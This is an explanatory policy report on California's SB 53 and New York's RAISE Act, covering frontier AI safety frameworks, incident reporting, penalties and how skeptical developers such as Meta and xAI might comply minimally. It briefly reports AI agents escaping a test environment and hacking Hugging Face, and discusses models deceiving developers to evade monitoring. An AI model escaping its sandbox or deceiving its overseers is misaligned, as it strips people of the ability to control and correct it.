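# California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI developers skeptical of catastrophic risk

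## Why the laws were written and which developers are skeptical

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. Several leading AI companies had voluntarily published safety plans before either law existed, and some of their chief executives speak openly of catastrophe. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp and builds the Llama and Muse models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok, fit this pattern less well. It is uncertain whether a duty to disclose changes anything at such companies, since a firm can publish a safety plan without believing in it.

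A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) included Meta's Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-3 among its examples as of March 2025. Because "most capable" is too vague for a court to apply, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A framework is the document in which such a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

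SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than people do in conversation, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public archive of AI policy documents, also excludes some risks, including those that arise when a model repeats information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

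Most of the harm that AI is known to cause today therefore falls outside the definition. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, listed scams, biased decisions and faked intimate images among the harms with established evidence. They put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a second group, for which the evidence was unclear but growing. SB 53 addresses this second group, so informed people can disagree with its premise.

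### From a promise in Seoul to a duty in California

Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had each agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would name the levels of risk it considered intolerable, called thresholds, and say what it would do if it reached them. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that could not bring the risk below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all.

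That promise was weak because the companies chose their own thresholds, could revise their approach if they explained why, and faced no penalty for falling short. Outsiders also could not easily tell which companies had kept it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Meta had published a framework but could not establish how far the company had carried it out. The institute concluded that xAI had substantially implemented its own framework, based on xAI's answers to a survey.

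California's legislature considered a much stronger bill that same year, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered developers who spent more than $100 million on building a model. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*. The text of *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required a safety protocol before training began, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits, and a new state oversight board, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025). A developer's private opinion of the risk would have mattered less under such a law, because the state could have contested the release itself.

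Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider where a system was used. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a disaster, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." But he wanted rules based on evidence, and he asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on what those rules should be.

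The group published its report on June 17, 2025, with Bommasani and Singer as lead writers. It addressed what the international review had called the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for good evidence, it may be too late. The group proposed using policy to produce the evidence, through public disclosure, incident reports, access for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Under this approach, which they called "trust but verify", companies would describe the risks and safeguards because they know most about their models, and others would have the means to check. As a warning, the group cited tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which had documented the risk of climate change internally while the public debate went on without those findings.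 Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI developers of the same motives.

They also reported that evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

SB 53 grew out of this report, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. It kept a threshold based on computing power, which he had criticized, but changed what a developer must do after crossing it. The developer must say what it does about catastrophic risk, but the state sets no standard for what it should do. The Assembly committee called this a "light-touch approach". New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Singer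 was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so this is partly the designers' own account. That aim matters in judging the law, because a company could give the state useful evidence without changing its behavior.

### Who is skeptical, and of what

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discusses the dangers of advanced AI in his essay of August 10, 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and how people might keep control of "superintelligence", his term for AI beyond human ability. He calls it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom, and he thinks the main danger is one company, government or machine holding all the power. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, quotes him calling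 such a superintelligence "literally impossible". His remedy is to give everyone a superintelligence of their own. He reasons that if only one person had a superhuman AI hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would all use it to repair their own systems. He also argues that many AI agents with different owners and aims would keep one another in check.

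Zuckerberg therefore regards delay as a danger in itself. In a Wall Street Journal interview in July, carried in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*, he said that optimism "should empirically be the default assumption" and complained that even a government review of 30 or 60 days was a long time in this field. The same article pointed out that Meta trails Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a general limit on speed could lock in their lead. Zuckerberg may well be sincere, but his view also suits Meta's position.

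Zuckerberg's disagreement with the thinking behind SB 53 is clearest on biological weapons. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He thinks labs should keep working to reduce the risk, and should change their strategy if harmful cases start to appear. Under a framework, by contrast, the developer decides in advance what it will do about a harm that has not happened. Bommasani and colleagues argued against waiting for cases, on the grounds that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that nuclear physics was far better understood than a chatbot's effect on a would-be poisoner, and on that narrow point he has a case.

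He also thinks the market already gives labs much of the incentive they need to make their models safe. In a post on X on September 15, 2026, after several rivals had called for a slowdown, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that nobody will use an agent that disobeys them, that labs face heavy liability if their models cause harm, and that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without any public appeal. The argument about users holds for harm to customers, but most victims of an engineered disease or a large cyberattack would be people who never used the product. Labs can be held liable for harm to those people, but only after it has happened.

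In one structural concession, Meta will give its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and to review whether each release meets them, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reported. The technology newsletter Platformer was unimpressed by Zuckerberg's essay and objected that it treats AI safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether anyone can control the systems. That is a fair reading, because although Zuckerberg does discuss control, his answer is again to spread the technology widely.

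Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, is a much clearer example of a skeptic. He opposed SB 1047 while he held the Meta post but has since left to found AMI Labs, so his views are no guide to Meta's present policy. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" enclosures for a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He said such incidents were entirely preventable. The Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reports further reasons he gave in Seoul on October 12. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces what people already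 know. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight, and that, given proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

LeCun's position is more compatible with disclosure than its tone suggests. If bad engineering causes agents to go rogue, a public account of how a company builds and tests the enclosures for its agents is useful, and someone who shares his view could write one in good faith.

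Judging by his stated beliefs, Elon Musk is not among the developers skeptical of catastrophic risk. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047 and said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, Fortune (2024) reported. He testified in 2026 that he feared a "Terminator outcome", and he has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12, 2026, for AI companies to slow down, and Musk replied, "Dario is right."

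Along with the appeal, Amodei had offered outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk suggested that companies review one another's models, but LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) noted that he did not explicitly commit xAI to the plan. xAI has also gone to court over other state AI laws. Its conduct is that of a skeptical developer, whatever Musk professes. More evidence of danger might in principle change Zuckerberg's mind at Meta, but Musk already says that the danger is real, so a disclosure law has to influence xAI by changing its priorities and costs.

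### Five ways disclosure could move an unwilling company

Both companies had already promised a framework in Seoul, so having one in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 changed their behavior. Meta's delay of Muse is also ambiguous evidence, because Zuckerberg presents it as ordinary good practice. Better evidence would be a change whose timing or wording follows the legal duty, preferably one that put the company at some disadvantage.

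The laws could change a skeptical company most directly through the work they require. To write a plan and follow it, a company has to assign staff, run tests and settle who decides when a result looks bad, and those routines can continue even if the boss remains indifferent. If this happened at Meta or xAI, one would expect the company to run tests it had not run before, set thresholds definite enough for a real result to cross, and eventually postpone or alter a release because of a test result. A company that complied only superficially would describe what it already did, in terms too vague for anyone to show that it had broken its plan.

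Liability for false statements can affect a developer's behavior even if the developer remains skeptical of catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, so a lawyer now has to check safety claims that once served as publicity. This should bring claims and practice closer together, but a company can achieve that either by improving its practice or by withdrawing claims. Signs of the effect would include corrected claims and newly documented safeguards, but also the quiet removal of old promises, such as the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks remain too high.

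Investors, customers and researchers can also put pressure on developers once every large developer has to publish the same kinds of document. Bommasani and colleagues expected transparency to encourage competition as well as accountability. This works only if somebody reads the documents and acts on them. Signs that it is working would be large customers asking about frameworks before signing a contract, investors raising them with management, and a company revising its plan after comparing poorly with its rivals. Companies ignoring low scores would be a sign that it is not working.

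Information can matter even if the company never changes its behavior, because officials may act on what they learn. The expected signs of this are incident reports, follow-up questions from regulators, and eventually an enforcement action or new rule that draws on the reports. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because a developer may have had no serious incidents, or it may have failed to notice or report them.

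Finally, staff may worry more about catastrophic risk than their employers do. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If that protection works, it should lead to complaints to the state or inside the company, looser confidentiality agreements, and occasional reversals of decisions after an employee objects. Much of this would not be public. The protection also depends on a developer having worried employees, and skeptical developers may have fewer of them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

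## What California's SB 53 requires and how it binds a developer

SB 53 lets each large frontier developer decide what goes into its safety framework, then requires the developer to follow it. Under the text in AGORA, the developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. The duty to comply is the main difference from the Seoul promises. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without necessarily breaking any law. Since January 1, 2026, such a breach by a large frontier developer has itself been illegal.

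However, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the state does not choose the policy. A developer whose leaders doubt the danger can therefore try to satisfy the law by promising very little. The wording of each duty determines how little it can promise.

### What a framework has to cover

A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, four of which concern testing and releasing models. The company must explain how it defines and assesses its thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

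The other six are about how the company runs itself. The company must describe how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance makes sure staff carry out the plan. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and when it revises the framework. Finally, it must address catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

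The verb "approaches" requires little, since a company that never hires outside evaluators can state that this is its approach. The Assembly committee similarly read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

The framework also only has to address catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The serious crimes in that definition are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The definition excludes information that is available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, falls in share prices, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

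The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, so a company can drop a commitment before publishing its reasons. Changing the framework would not easily excuse an earlier breach, because the old version was in force when the breach happened.

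The separate ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers a large developer's statements about whether it is following its framework. The ban's wording is not limited to official documents, so a company could presumably break it in a press release or an interview.

The rule has an exception for statements made in good faith that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose leaders sincerely think its model is harmless may say so if that belief is reasonable given what they know. Sincerity alone would not protect the company if its own tests suggested otherwise. The exception applies only to statements, so a company cannot use it as a defense for failing to follow its framework.

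### What developers must report, and to whom

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. If the framework calls for only one test, the report can be short.

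Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law requires no transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because it counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. Instead, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that does no such assessments could argue that it has nothing to send.

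Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
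- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only reports from developers. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of California's.

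The whistleblower rules protect "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a complaint, and share complaints every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a complaint accuses.

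A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the complaint contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the complaint. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also widens that protection by making it illegal for a company to breach its framework.

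### Whether Meta and xAI were covered in January 2026

The law covers a company once it has begun training a frontier model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if the model is unfinished. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The revenue test for large developers includes the revenue of affiliates. These include companies under common control, so the revenue of Musk's SpaceX would count toward xAI's total.

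xAI had passed the threshold well before the law took effect. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power went into AI models, put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. In Epoch AI's data it was the first model above 10^26, in February 2025.

It was less clear whether SB 53 covered Meta. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted three models above the threshold in Epoch AI's data as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* included Meta among five to eight covered companies, though it wrongly said that no existing model had reached the threshold.

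CSIS's conclusion is too firm, because Epoch AI can count only models whose computing power it can estimate. The estimates are also rough near the threshold. In its 2025 list, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but CSIS counted it as above 10^26. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labeled the figure speculative.

It is even harder to tell whether Meta's newer models exceed the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the company unveiled Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. The usual estimate of training operations is the number of parameters times the amount of training data times about six, but Meta disclosed neither number, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta described three ways of scaling up the model: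 initial training, reinforcement learning, and letting it reason for longer when it answers. Only the first two count toward the threshold, so a strong test score would not show that the model exceeded it.

If Meta had neither trained nor begun training a qualifying model by January 1, 2026, SB 53 did not require it to have a framework on that date, and its existing one remained voluntary. The law does not require a company to disclose how many operations it used in training. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The doubt about coverage should shrink as models grow, since Epoch AI projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027.

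### A framework written by a skeptic

A large frontier developer with revenue just above $500 million might have leaders who think the risk of catastrophe is negligible. To obey the law at the lowest possible cost, they might write a framework with very high thresholds and almost no testing.

| Duty | What the company does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Define thresholds | Sets its biological threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through every step of making and releasing a deadly pathogen | Complies, because the law sets no upper limit |
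| Assess models against them | Runs one automated set of questions before each release | Complies, because the law sets no minimum |
| Apply safeguards | Promises extra safeguards only if a model reaches a threshold | Complies, and may never have to add any |
| Describe use of outside evaluators | States that it uses none | Probably complies |
| Incorporate standards | States that it considered the main standards and adopted none | Open to argument, since the law refers to "incorporating" them |
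| Secure model weights | Describes its ordinary corporate security | Complies |
| Describe governance and incident response | Gives both jobs to the head of product | Complies |
| Address internal use | Runs the same questions before staff start using a model | Complies |
| Review the framework yearly | Rereads it every December and changes nothing | Complies |
| Publish a transparency report | Adds the test result to the model card and states that no outsider took part | Complies |

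The attorney general could argue that such a thin framework is not the "compliant document" the law requires. That argument would be easy to make if the company had skipped one of the ten subjects, but much harder if it had only given a short answer, because the law gives a court few standards for judging the answer.

The company could still break the law in several ways. If its engineers skipped the questions to meet a launch date, it would have violated its own framework, even if the test was trivial. If its marketing staff wrote that independent experts had checked the model for biological risk, the statement would be false. If the model did badly on the questions but the company announced that the model posed no danger, a court would have to decide whether the announcement was reasonable.

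Even with high thresholds, the company would also have to report incidents, because the law itself defines them. If it fired a covered employee for telling the attorney general about the skipped test, that employee could sue.

But the attorney general could not use SB 53 to challenge the release of a model that fell just short of the company's thresholds. The company could even legally release a model above them if it had promised only to add some extra safeguards and had done so. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes the same criticism. If a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using, SB 53 itself does not require the company to reduce it.

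Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the company in the example, that maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Meta planned up to $145 billion in capital spending for the year, and $1 million is about 0.0007% of that.

The law does not explain how to count violations, so repeated breaches could bring multiple fines. Even 100 maximum fines would equal only 0.07% of Meta's capital spending. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it.

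The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, according to the Assembly committee. That objection is reasonable for small errors, although fines for those should be well below the maximum because the penalty depends on severity. If a company of Meta's size committed a serious breach, the fine would hardly matter to it. Its lawyers would probably worry more about a public lawsuit over safety, with company emails as evidence.

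The penalty also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that makes 50 specific promises can be penalized for breaking any of them, while the skeptic in the example has made perhaps five. A careful company therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one, though customers or investors could offset this by punishing the careless one for its thin framework.

### What the September 2025 amendments removed

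Earlier versions of the bill would have made this strategy harder. According to the bill's official digest, it once required a safety protocol describing, "in specific detail", how the developer tested for catastrophic risk. The final version requires the developer to describe only how it approaches the ten subjects. This change probably helps a skeptical developer more than any other change to the bill.

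The bill would also have required yearly audits by an independent third party. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its own protocol, and would have sent the attorney general a summary. The auditor would have had a good chance of discovering the skipped test in the example.

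The Assembly committee's analysis of September 11, 2025, lists many changes made to the bill to address opponents' concerns. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so a single violation could no longer cost the company in the example 2% of its revenue. Another added the good-faith exception. Under a third, developers would no longer publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. A fourth removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which the committee noted left out auditors and "red-teamers", outsiders whom companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses.

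The amendments also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm, so a developer that discovers the theft of a frontier model's weights does not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless someone has been injured or killed. By then a warning to the state may be of little use. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

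SB 53 is far milder than SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed bill would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

### Self-chosen promises and missing checks

In a November 2025 paper, ARI criticized SB 53 for lacking verification and standards. It argued that without audits, enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state might act only in egregious cases. Even if the state could verify every promise, ARI argued, a company could still write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". ARI opposed copying SB 53 into federal law but accepted that it was a good first step for transparency.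 It also quoted Newsom's assessment that the law "does a little, not enough."

Illinois has since dealt with the first problem. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that leading AI companies there will need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The audits start on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Such an audit would catch a company that lied about its tests, but the company in the example would pass if it ran its one set of questions every time, because the auditor would check its conduct only against its own low standard.

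Supporters of SB 53 rely on the working group's case for gathering evidence first. Brookings thinks the state can do this without freezing the technology. Testing methods are still changing quickly, and a legislature that fixed a list of tests in 2025 might well have chosen the wrong ones. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized report on incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower complaints. Lawmakers could use these reports and the published frameworks to write stricter rules.

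This argument is stronger for evidence about companies than for evidence about models. Lawmakers can at least tell from a thin framework that a company does little, and they can compare it with its rivals' frameworks. But a company that does not test for biological risk has no results to publish, so the law produces the least information about models whose developers investigate them least. Brookings itself left open whether transparency reports would contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

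Anthropic, the only major developer to support the bill openly, made a different argument for it in a letter that the Assembly committee quoted. It warned that without the law, competition could give companies growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) similarly saw value in extending careful developers' practices to companies that had not adopted them, such as xAI. Under SB 53, a company can still cut back its safety program by rewriting its framework at any time, but a large developer that makes a material cut to its framework must publish the new version and the reason for the change within 30 days.

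## New York's RAISE Act and how it was rewritten

New York's legislature tried to let the state contest the release of a dangerous model, which Newsom's veto had prevented in California. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed both houses on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after lawmakers had promised to replace it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that she often agrees to sign a bill rather than veto it if legislators then amend it as she asks. On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which repealed the earlier text and follows SB 53 closely.

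The act that Hochul signed in December was therefore still the June bill, although much of the commentary at the time described the replacement. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, pointed out that the signed act still defined covered companies by their spending on computing power, not their revenue. The act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. On a literal reading, the June bill was in force for about a week. The replacement moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

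### What the June 2025 bill would have done

The most important rule in the June bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included much of a company's own use of a model, but not training or testing it.

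The bill also required the safety plan to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if carried out. The skeptical company in the earlier example would have had trouble meeting that standard. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

| Subject | June 2025 bill, signed in December | March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
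| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Content of the safety plan | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A detailed description of how the company handles ten subjects |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Unredacted plan | Open to the attorney general on request | Company keeps the redacted material for five years |
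| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Public report on each new model | None | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | None provided for in the act |

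The cut in penalties attracted attention, but the removal of the ban matters more for a company of Meta's size. Even a $30 million penalty would have been about 0.02% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A court order to withdraw a model could have cost the company far more, and the court would have judged the risk independently of Zuckerberg's view.

The amendment also dropped some smaller models from the bill's coverage. Under the June bill, a model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its output, counted as a frontier model if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing power to make it. The final law has no such rule, so a company could keep its largest model in-house and sell a distilled version without a transparency report if the distilled version took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

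Some of the changes made the law stricter. The June bill prohibited only false or misleading statements that a developer made knowingly, and only in or about the documents it produced under the act. The amendment also covers other statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer can violate it by making a claim that it believes sincerely but unreasonably. It also added the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries, but gave up New York's power over the release itself.

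### Why Hochul wanted the changes

In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She said the agreed changes would make companies publish frameworks "with standardized criteria." She also wanted New York to match California. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews quotes her calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

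Her complaint about specificity has some merit. The bill never defined an unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to guess how a court would judge a model that nobody had yet used. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion". That objection is a little overstated, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, and courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care. Hochul could have asked for a definition, but the amendment removed the rule altogether.

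Pressure from the industry, including Meta, also contributed to the changes. Andrews attributes them to the conflict between that pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. According to Berman and Oberfield, Hochul pushed hard for lower penalties, while an attempt to extend the incident-reporting deadline to as many as 15 days failed.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors still celebrated. Gounardes called the act "an enormous win for the safety of our communities", and Bores called it "critical legislation to begin setting the rules of the road". Their press release listed what New York had gained over California but did not mention the lost ban. Berman and Oberfield concluded that the law did not go substantively further than SB 53. They are right about releases, which neither state can stop under these laws, but they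 underrate the new office.

### What New York adds for a reluctant company

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. The office can adopt regulations to carry out the act. It can also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or to report or publish more, including information after an incident. The office could therefore raise the minimum that companies must publish, while in California companies can expect the minimum to hold until the legislature changes the law.

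The office's power is limited. The act mentions extra reporting and publication but nothing like a power to set safety standards or block a release, so a regulation that tried to revive the June ban would probably fail in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority over rules and enforcement as broad. That seems right for disclosure rules but not for enforcement, because the office can penalize companies only over registration and fees, and the attorney general has to sue over everything else.

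The RAISE Act also words the framework duty slightly more strictly. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. If a company covered biological risk in two vague sentences, New York's attorney general would have a better argument than California's that the document did not comply.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's main owners and people whom officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

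This list could help settle whether the laws cover Meta. If Meta registers in New York, it will in effect accept that it is a large frontier developer, and if it does not, the state can ask why. The office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for such a firm. The attorney general could perhaps also seek the $1 million penalty, since the disclosure statement is a document the act requires.

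Registered companies pay for the office in proportional shares, so a skeptical developer will help fund its own supervisor, and the office will depend less on the state budget.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) interprets California's law as covering only incidents that a company definitely knows about. On that reading, a company could delay its report in California, but not in New York, by leaving its investigation unfinished. Even in New York, a company that hardly monitors its models may never learn enough to have to report. New York's deadline also applies to the same narrow list of incidents as California's, most of which involve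 actual harm.

Skadden also reports that, according to Hochul's memo, developers may describe the limits of what they know about incidents in models that unaffiliated third parties have modified. This would suit a company such as Meta, which has let others download and adapt its Llama models. The amended text has no such provision, but it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

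New York is also stricter than California about internal use. A company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state in writing. The office may share these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share them among states.

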